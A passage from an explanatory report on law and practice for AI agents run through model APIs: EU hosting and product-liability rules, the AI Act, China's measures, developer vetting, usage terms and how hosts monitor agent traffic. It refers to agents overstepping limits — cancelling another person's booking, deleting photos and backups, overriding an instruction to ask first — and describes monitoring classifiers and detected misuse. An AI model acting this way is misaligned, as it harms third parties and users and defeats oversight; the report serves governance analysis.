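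Article 17 requires a hosting service that removes content, or suspends or closes an account, to give the customer a clear statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts, the law or contract term relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal. The duty applies when the host acts because information the customer provided is illegal or breaks the host's terms. If a host cuts off a deployer because the host's own model has started to misbehave, the deployer may have provided nothing objectionable. On a literal reading, it would then not be entitled to an explanation.

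### Whether an API host is a hosting service

The definition of hosting depends on storage, but an API host mainly generates text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is still a hosting service in two respects. It stores users' prompts so that they can return to a conversation, and it stores custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and documents and can publish for others. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's replies do not qualify. They cite a 2023 article by Hacker and colleagues, who conclude that large generative models fall outside the definition altogether, because users request the text but the model produces it. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes a scholarly consensus that such services are not platforms and should not get platforms' defences.

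The argument from stored prompts is weaker for an API than for ChatGPT. OpenClaw resends the conversation with each request, so Anthropic doesn't need to store it for Bird. If Anthropic keeps a log for its own security, it doesn't do so at Bird's request. An API host comes closer to the definition of a hosting service when it stores a deployer's files, standing instructions or whole agents. It could then be a hosting service for the instructions, but not for what the model does with them. Like Section 230, the exemption fits misuse better than misalignment. If a deployer stores instructions to defraud pensioners, a victim can point to illegal content that the host can delete. But a misaligned agent's instructions may be lawful, in which case the host has no illegal content to delete.

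In June 2026 the EU's highest court made the exemption harder to claim. Coyote, a French company whose driving app passes on users' reports from the road, had challenged a ban on alerts about certain police checks. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a press release on the judgment, explains that a hosting service is exempt only if it has neither knowledge of nor control over the information it stores. A company whose algorithm decides whether, how and in what order to pass on users' information has control, so it is not exempt. An API host's model composes the reply, which surely gives the host more control than ranking drivers' reports would.

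The court was interpreting the E-Commerce Directive, which the Digital Services Act has since replaced on this point. In *EU*, a commentary for the law firm Linklaters, Church (2026) doubts that the newer law would change the result, because one of its recitals also excludes services that have knowledge "or control". But Church adds that the new law's extra duties for the largest platforms might lead the court to be more lenient.

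German courts have begun to consider who is responsible for what a model writes. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had associated a publisher with subscription traps in a summary that mixed in facts about unrelated companies. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should have to act only once it knew of an obvious violation. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the court treated the statements as Google's own because some appeared in none of the linked pages and only Google could influence the system's output. The court also held that the Digital Services Act did not displace the German rules.

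Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes the Munich ruling as part of a convergence with courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but that conclusion is premature because a Berlin court reached the opposite result four days after Munich. In the Hamburg case, the court issued a preliminary injunction against a false statement that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted about a German association (Hogan Lovells, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*). The Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the results as summaries of other websites and that the operator merely provides the technical framework (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Munich and Berlin rulings can coexist because the claims rested on different laws.

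None of these cases settles whether an API host is liable, because Google and xAI each made the model and also presented its output to the public. The Hamm case partly separates those roles. A medical practice's website chatbot had misdescribed the doctors' specialism to consumers, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court held the practice responsible, refusing to let it treat the chatbot as a third party. On that reasoning, a claimant would sue the deployer first and would need a further argument to hold the model's supplier liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may give further guidance, since the Hamm court has allowed an appeal.

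If an API host is not a hosting service, it loses the exemption but is not subject to the duties in Articles 16 and 17. It may also lose the protection against general monitoring; Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) reads the Coyote judgment this way. EU law would not then automatically require the host to monitor everyone, but a member state would face one fewer obstacle to imposing that duty.

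Regulators have so far dealt with the consumer product. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, based on the 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks from January 2027, and that the status of ordinary chat is still unsettled. The Digital Services Act applies to each service separately, so the designation does not cover the API through which deployers rent GPT models.

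A distributor fits the definition more easily, because it stores a package that a developer chose to upload. Even so, Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found that sites offering models for download fell between platform regulation and AI regulation. They point out that a model is a tool as well as content, so a distributor cannot judge it by its contents alone. App stores have further duties under the Act, such as handling complaints from the developers they remove.

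### What the AI Act asks of model providers

The AI Act sets out three roles with different duties. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds an agent on Claude is the provider of an AI *system*, and a business that uses the agent at work is the *deployer*. The duties for models fall on the company that makes the model, so a cloud company that only serves another developer's model has very few of them.

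Article 53 requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. The documentation must cover, among other things, the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into and its usage policy. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, promise to answer builders' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

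Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must assess and reduce risks on a European scale, run tests that include adversarial testing, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Code's examples of safety measures come close to policing agents. They include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, initially limiting API access to vetted users, and supporting identifiers and incident monitoring for agents. A provider can follow the Code without adopting all of them.

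Neither article requires a model provider to monitor a particular customer's agent or cut it off. An incident involving a single waitlist is far from a systemic risk, although a model that broke through access controls for thousands of customers might be one. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but that would affect every agent built on it.

Most duties concerning a specific agent fall on its builder and the business that uses it, and they apply only if the system is "high-risk", for example because it ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The builder of a hiring agent must design it for logging and human oversight and correct it if it does not comply. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. These duties do not apply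 to a booking agent. If Bird had lived in Europe, his private use would have been exempt, and OpenClaw would have been largely exempt because it is free and open-source software. Only Anthropic would have had substantial duties, and those would have concerned Claude in general.

Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. The original provider must then supply information, technical access and other help, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception gives hosts a reason to ban high-risk uses in their terms. If the use is allowed, the supplier of a component and the builder of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and assistance the builder needs. A host that supplies a model for a hiring agent would have to sign such an agreement,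 which could include access to logs or notice of model changes.

That article is in the chapter on high-risk systems, which the EU has just postponed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the package expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The dates in the table also draw on *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, and on ComplexDiscovery.

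| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's full enforcement powers, including fines on model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models already on the market before August 2025 |
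| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, along with Article 25 for those systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery |

As of early December 2026, a host that makes its own model must already document it and manage its risks, and the AI Office can fine the host for failing to do so. The host's duties concerning particular high-risk agents take effect a year later.

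### Product liability and control after sale

The AI Act does not provide compensation for harm. The Commission proposed a companion law on fault-based claims for harm caused by AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims for compensation therefore depend on national law and the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so a repeat of the gym case with the same version of Claude would probably fall outside the new directive.

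As in American strict liability, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Under the directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, software is a product even when customers reach it through the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The policy brief *AI Agents, Liability and Lessons from the Automated Vehicles Act* (Interface, 2025) expects the directive to apply to agents, but warns that it will be hard to establish who is responsible when neither developer nor user foresaw the harm.

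A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if that manufacturer had control over the integration and the component caused the defect. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. An agent can do little without its model, so a model served through an API seems to qualify.

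Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also depends on its control over the product after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. An API host can change its model for every customer at any time, so it would find it very hard to argue that the model was outside its control. The maker of an open-weight model has a better argument, since it can publish a new version but cannot make anybody install it.

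### A claim over deleted photographs

Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon pays a small company for an agent that tidies her computer. The agent, released in February 2027, is built on a model that the company rents through an API. She asks the agent to free up space, and it deletes twenty years of family photographs and then empties the backup.

She can sue, because the directive protects individuals. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Her photographs are therefore covered, but they would not be if she were a freelance photographer and the files were for clients. Her compensation may be modest, because she can clearly recover the cost of restoring the files, but payment for their sentimental value depends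 on French law.

She then has to show a defect. A court might readily find the finished agent defective, because an agent sold for tidying files should not destroy them without asking. But the API host will say the model was sound and that the small company was wrong to let it delete files without confirmation. The directive gives a component maker a defence if it can prove that the fault lies in the design of the larger product or in instructions from that product's manufacturer. She might answer with evidence that the same model ignores limits in many other agents, or that the problem began after the host updated it.

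Most of that evidence is in the host's logs. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the host to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the host refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that either is likely. These rules matter a great deal in cases involving agents because a victim can rarely reconstruct why a model did something.

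If the host and the small company are both liable, the injured person can recover the whole sum from either one, which the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* calls joint and several liability. The host is likely to be richer, so it is the obvious one to pursue, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the small company. The host's terms of service can settle how the two companies share the bill, but they cannot reduce what the host owes the injured person, because no contract can exclude or limit that liability (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

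Because the new rules start on 9 December 2026, a host that first offered its model that September might argue that the old rules cover this component, even though the agent is new. A substantial update to the model after 9 December would weaken the argument, because the directive can treat a substantially modified product as a new one. No court has yet had the chance to decide how this works for a model that changes every few weeks.

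The directive excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If the teacher had used a volunteers' program like OpenClaw, she could not sue the volunteers under the directive. She might still have a claim against the API host, since the rented model is itself a commercial product, but she would have to prove that the model was defective without relying on the agent's faulty design.

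The displaced gym member's claim would fail here for the same reason as in California, because a lost place in a class is not damage the directive covers. The booking company could not use the directive because it is a company. Nor could a business whose database an agent wipes, even though it might lose far more than the teacher. Such victims can still sue for breach of contract or for fault under national law, where they face much the same questions about a host's duty to strangers as American claimants do.

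### China's duty to act and report

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and their definition of a provider expressly includes anyone who offers generative AI through an API.

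Article 14 imposes two duties. A provider that discovers *illegal content* must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further), and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers *a user engaging in illegal activity* must act against the user in line with the law and the contract. It can warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or terminate the service. It must also keep records and report the user.

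Like the European exemption, these duties begin when the provider discovers something. But a Chinese provider that then fails to act has broken a rule, whether or not anyone sues, while a European hosting service loses a defence. The Chinese duty to report users is also much broader. The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to report a customer on its own initiative only when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Measures have no equivalent of the European ban on general monitoring. They also make providers responsible as producers of online content, so a Chinese API host could hardly present itself as a neutral store of other people's information.

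The duty to act against users is aimed at misuse. Bird was not using Claude to break the law in any ordinary sense, so a Chinese host in Anthropic's position might not have had to warn or suspend him. The duty to act on illegal content applies whatever the user wanted, and it provides for retraining, which may be needed to correct misalignment. But the Measures define generative AI as technology that produces text, images, audio, video and similar content, so a regulator would have to treat a command to cancel a reservation as illegal content, which is possible but strained.

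Later Chinese rules have also focused mostly on content. Rules on labelling AI-generated material took effect in September 2025, and that December the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. Neither set was designed for software that books, buys or deletes things on someone's behalf.

The Measures also require providers to protect what users type and forbid them from unlawfully keeping input records that could identify someone. A host must therefore preserve evidence about an offending user while limiting what it keeps about everyone else. Article 14 does not specify how closely a host must look to "discover" an offence, or how certain it must be before it reports a customer to the state.

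## Vetting developers and setting the terms of use

American and European law seldom requires hosts to vet developers before giving them access to a model. Hosts therefore set most of the conditions for access themselves, through sign-up procedures and contracts. OpenAI's conditions have changed considerably over the years.

### From review before launch to monitoring afterwards

OpenAI used to approve applications one at a time. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) begins in February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. By November 2021 OpenAI had a list of uses it would almost always approve. On 9 March 2022 it reorganised its rules under the title "App Review", a process in which developers submitted an application and waited for approval.

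On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers go ahead as soon as they submitted their applications, as long as they followed the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it dropped registration as well and announced that it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

OpenAI gave no reason in the changelog. Two plausible reasons are the number of developers and how little reviewers can learn from the description of a general-purpose agent. If Bird had needed approval, he would have described a personal assistant that reads his messages and makes bookings, which was true and sounds harmless. Monitoring shows what an agent does, but only once it has started, which would have been too late at the gym.

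### Prior approval returns for intermediaries

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required "prior review and approval" for model-access intermediaries and other services that give third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary application does not need approval merely because a model powers its features. HubSpot can therefore keep offering Breeze without approval, while a service that forwards its customers' prompts to GPT models has to apply. Platforms on which businesses write their own instructions and choose their own model are harder to classify, and the policy contains no test for them.

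OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the requirement without explaining it. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI can no longer see who the customer is at this point in the chain, and vetting the intermediary gives it a chance to require checks further down. But the same update restated the ban on using OpenAI's output to train rival models, so the company may have been at least as worried about copying as about misbehaving agents.

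The rule may even be looser than earlier terms for some intermediaries. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which appear to predate its current Services Agreement, barred customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly forbids reselling Claude through unauthorised means, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

### Open sign-up and identity checks

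The cheapest way to admit developers is *open sign-up*, which requires little more than an email address and a payment card. It stops few people apart from those whose payment fails or who are visibly in a country the host does not serve. Anyone the host bans can open another account, and a determined customer can open thousands. Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era* cites evidence, published by Anthropic in February 2026, that three Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to train their own models on its answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy agent could produce in legitimate use, so the volume on any single account need not have looked suspicious.

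Two months later, Anthropic began asking some users for a passport and a selfie. Didit, which sells identity checks and so has an interest in the claim, thinks the sequence is no coincidence. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports a broader aim of reducing misuse. Anthropic may request identification when a user tries to access certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, but it did not specify which uses would trigger a request. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and does not train models on them.

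An identity check catches a banned person who comes back under the same name, and gives investigators somebody to contact after an incident. It also shuts out honest users who lack the right documents, and creates a store of passport images that would attract thieves. People can get around the check by borrowing a verified account, paying a stranger to pass it for them, or buying access from a careless intermediary. Anthropic evidently expects such workarounds, since its policy forbids giving a banned person access through someone else's account.

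Identity checks do very little to address misalignment. Bird acted under his own name and would presumably have passed one. Anthropic could not have predicted from his identity how Claude would respond when he asked about a waitlist.

### Approval by type of use

OpenAI used App Review to assess what developers wanted to build, and it still assesses proposed uses in exceptional cases. National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses need its approval. It may also exempt a partner from some of its other rules after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Such an approval covers only that partner, that use and those conditions.

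Approval by use lets the reviewer examine the agent's permissions as well as the person behind it, which an identity check does not. Someone reviewing the file-tidying agent from Lyon could have asked why it was able to empty a backup. That question does not depend on anyone's intentions, so approval by use is probably the best entry check against misalignment, provided the reviewer thinks of the right question.

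Vetting is slow, and the delay hurts small developers most. It may also add to an American host's product liability risk if the host's reviewers help redesign the agent. A dishonest developer can describe one product and launch another. Even an honest developer's product may outgrow its description within weeks, since connecting an agent to a new tool can take just an afternoon. To keep its approvals accurate, a host would have to review every significant change.

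### Verified access to sensitive capabilities

A host can also accept all customers, block the most dangerous capabilities by default, and unlock them for customers who show they need them. Anthropic runs verification programmes of this kind for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how one vetting scheme works. Anybody can use the generally available models to review code or patch known flaws. Filters may block riskier work, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable or running a *penetration test*, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Approved customers face fewer blocks, depending on their tier.

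| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with the US government involved in each review | 25 | None |

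The evidence requirements get stricter with each tier. An applicant for Defense Access verifies its identity, describes its work and confirms some security measures. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised industry credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It must also supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse.

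Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security company needs separate permission for each service it sells to clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, so a company cannot use its approval to offer the public a hacking agent.

Legitimate professionals bear most of the burden. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company promised trusted access to address this. Cybersecurity applicants can also be disadvantaged by factors beyond their control. According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers the legal environment in which an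 organisation operates and whether someone could compel it to share its access.

A criminal could get access to the unlocked model by stealing an approved customer's credentials or getting help from one of its employees. To limit how long stolen credentials work, Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. Defense Access will stop accepting these keys on 15 December 2026. But Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for many of the security measures, including the background checks it requires for the higher tiers.

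The default blocks help against misalignment because they apply whether an agent decides on its own to break into a server or a criminal orders it to. They might not have stopped the gym agent, since cancelling a reservation through an API that checks nothing looks much like ordinary use. The programme could make misalignment more dangerous in approved customers' agents. Anthropic loosens the filters because it trusts the organisation, but a trustworthy testing firm's agent can still move from the client's systems into somebody else's.

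### The American know-your-customer proposal

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and the US government has considered a similar rule for companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the copy used for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Nothing suggests that it has since become binding. In December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still urging the government to make cloud providers screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behaviour, according to *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026).

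A different Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and it is easy to confuse the two. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this rule is an export control that requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they are for a data centre giving large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centre operators will have to find out where their biggest customers are headquartered, but the rule does not require them to check what any customer's agent does.

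The 2024 proposal would not do much about agents either. It covers rented infrastructure, and a developer who calls a model through an API may never rent a server. It would be more relevant to open-weight models, which customers can run on rented machines without involving the model's maker, and Smith makes this argument for it. Critics doubted that it would achieve even its original purpose of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shared that aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective.

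### What the terms demand of deployers

After accepting a developer, a host governs its conduct mainly through the contract. The 12 November 2026 version of Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who sends Claude a request, including developers who reach it through a cloud company and people who use products built on it. Users are responsible for ensuring that "agents they build or deploy" comply with the policy, including when the agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems.

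The policy is stricter in 11 areas, such as medicine, credit and employment, when Claude makes recommendations about individuals. A qualified person must review each recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. Some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk rules to consumer-facing uses, but the current text has no such limit. A European employer whose hiring agent runs on Claude must therefore already have a qualified person review the agent's rankings, more than a year before the AI Act's rules on human oversight apply.

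The most concrete rules concern machinery that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model.

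OpenAI bars customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing, employment, finance and critical infrastructure. The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording suits agents better because it explicitly covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. It would probably not cover a place in a pilates class or the photographs that the agent in Lyon deleted.

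These terms also determine who pays when a claim arises. Under OpenAI's older Business Terms, a customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including its users' activity. If a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application, the customer must also *indemnify* OpenAI, meaning that it covers OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs. The contract caps each side's liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

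Suppose the company in Lyon had rented its model on these terms for €6,000 a year, and its agent caused €500,000 of damage. If the victims sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could demand the whole sum from the company, but if the company sued OpenAI over a faulty model, it could normally recover no more than €6,000. The victims can still sue OpenAI wherever the law gives them a claim, and OpenAI would recover little under the indemnity if the company were bankrupt.

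The same approach applies to agents that OpenAI supplies itself. Its *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions of its personal agents, called "dots", and for overseeing them in a way that suits the task. No outside deployer is involved, so responsibility passes directly from OpenAI, which made both the model and the agent, to the user.

The host's own commitments are much looser. Anthropic "may" warn, slow down, suspend or terminate a customer it suspects of a violation. OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review or remove outside applications that connect to ChatGPT, and its terms for those applications' developers repeat that it has no obligation to monitor them. Both companies say publicly that they monitor for violations. If an American host said this and did no monitoring, it might be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can punish, but the statement does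 not commit the host to any particular level of care.

### When nobody intended the breach

Most clauses in these policies forbid using a model for particular purposes. Anthropic prohibits exploiting a vulnerability without the system owner's permission, which fairly describes what happened at the gym, but Bird did not use Claude for that purpose. However, the clause on agents makes people responsible for ensuring that their agents comply, so Bird would probably have broken the current policy if it had applied in April 2026. Anthropic could then have suspended him without showing that he meant any harm.

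OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access, even without a breach of its terms, where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". A host with terms like these will usually have the contractual right to cut off a misaligned agent.

It is less clear that the terms make misalignment rarer. Bird could have narrowed his agent's permissions or read its log more often, but he could not retrain Claude. If a model update led thousands of agents to ignore access limits, thousands of deployers would be in breach at once, and only the host could correct the cause. The Business Terms do not require OpenAI to do so, because they disclaim any promise "that defects will be corrected".

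Clauses that prescribe a specific safeguard are more useful here. A limit on a robot arm's force holds even if the model's command exceeds it. Human review can also catch an action that nobody requested, though a reviewer who approves hundreds of routine steps may stop reading them. Neither usage policy has a general equivalent of the force limit for software. Such a clause could require the program around the model to block commands such as emptying a backup or cancelling another customer's booking until a person confirms them.

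In the IMDA working group's example, Alice had only a written instruction to ask first, which her agent considered and overrode. If the surrounding program had blocked the agent from acting without her confirmation, the safeguard would not have depended on the model's judgement. However, an agent that waits for confirmation at midnight may well miss the class.

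## Watching how agents behave

A term requiring human review of hiring decisions does little good if nobody notices when a deployer ignores it. An API host looking for violations can examine only the text of requests and replies.

### What reaches the host

The agent in Lyon that deleted a teacher's photographs would go through the same cycle of requests and replies as Bird's. Its host would receive the small company's standing instructions, a description of each tool (one to list files, one to delete them and one to empty the backup) and the teacher's message asking for more space. After the model's first *tool call* (a command to use a tool), the host would also receive the list of files. The host would therefore be fairly well placed to notice a problem when the model called the tool to delete the photographs.

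The host still cannot tell whether the software carried out the command, because the software might first ask the teacher to confirm it or be running on a test copy. The host also has to rely on the deployer's description of what each tool does. It learns the outcome only if the software reports it in a later request, and even then it could learn that 12,000 files are gone without learning that they were the only copies. If the deletion is the agent's last step, or if the software then switches to another company's model, the host receives nothing more.

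### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what a host can see of its customers' agents. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call along with the standing instructions and the conversation so far, and rated the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A high autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be operating independently rather than following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores.

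Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classified 73% as having a human involved in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls in this sample. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones.

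These figures are rough. When Anthropic checked ratings by hand, it found that Claude's ratings sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, so it treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, a person may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe. One group of calls, which involved hiding backdoors in software to steal API keys, had an average risk of 6.0, one of the highest, but Anthropic believes that many calls of this sort were security tests. It also could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

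Anthropic gives restaurant reservations as an example of a small, well-defined task with low autonomy. The gym agent's cancellation could easily have looked like the same kind of task, especially because the agent described it as a test.

The biggest gap in what Anthropic can observe is the order of events. The company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session of an agent's work, so it had to analyse each request in isolation. A program like OpenClaw resends the conversation with each request, but that record may be incomplete because the deployer's software decides what to include. The software can shorten the history, or split a job among several sub-agents that each start with a blank conversation.

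Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. It found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic could not make the same comparison for other companies' agents because it cannot see how experienced their users are.

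To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out any group of actions that came from too few customers or too few calls. This is sensible in a survey of ordinary use, but the results would probably have missed a single deployer's agent breaking into booking systems. The study is therefore better evidence of how people use agents than of how often agents misbehave.

### How hosts look for misbehaviour

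The fastest method is a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes one that can stop a request before the customer receives any of the reply. Anthropic blocks activities such as developing ransomware and extracting data in bulk in real time on its most capable models, as Guru, Moix and Klein report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). It also uses probes, which in machine learning are usually small classifiers that work on a model's internal signals instead of its text, so only a company running the model can use them.

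Only an immediate block could have saved the displaced gym member's place, but a ransomware classifier is not designed to flag a cancellation.

Other harm becomes visible only when a host reviews many requests together. A request to list the accounts on a network might come from an administrator doing routine work, but it looks very different if it comes just after a password is stolen and just before a mass export of data. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude Code did most of the tactical work. The attackers used 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues found that dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number, but the campaign stood out because the attackers' software chained the techniques together with little human input. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such chains, but on the API it will first have to work out which requests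 belong together.

Deployers can help by labelling their traffic. Many send all their users' requests through one account, so a host cannot tell the users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a *safety identifier* to requests, a code that stands for one end user. It recommends making the code by *hashing* the user's name or email address, or converting it into a string that does not reveal the original. The host can then group one person's requests and act against that person alone. OpenAI warns that, for some cybersecurity models, it may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access over suspicious activity if the organisation has not supplied identifiers.

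A safety identifier identifies a person, not an agent, so ten agents working for one user may all share it. If one of them is misaligned, blocking the identifier also blocks the other nine and cuts off a user who may have done nothing wrong. Identifiers could still help a host distinguish misalignment from misuse. If the same forbidden action appears under hundreds of unrelated identifiers at several deployers, a fault in the model or in shared software is a more likely cause than hundreds of users independently asking for it.

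Hosts also depend on outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources, along with the company's own tools and enforcement team, as ways of finding concerning activity. An outside report can describe an agent's effects on the world, which are missing from the host's traffic. Staff at a gym can see that a member has lost a place even if nothing in the agent's text looks alarming, though they may not know which host to tell.

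### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigations by the company's Threat Intelligence team had identified them. The accounts were only some of those Anthropic banned in that period, and the researchers chose them because there was enough detail to classify what each had done. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 actions. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it for *lateral movement*, spreading from one compromised computer to others on the network.

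Each account also received a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the actor posed, including how clear the intent was, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

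We cannot tell from the study how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed or how many innocent ones it banned. The sample may also overrepresent attackers whose activity Anthropic could see well. About 80% of the attackers studied misused Claude Code, the product in which the company can follow whole sessions. Attackers may prefer a good programming agent, or Anthropic may find it easier to collect enough detail there. Either way, the study provides little evidence about how well a host can detect attacks made through other companies' agents.

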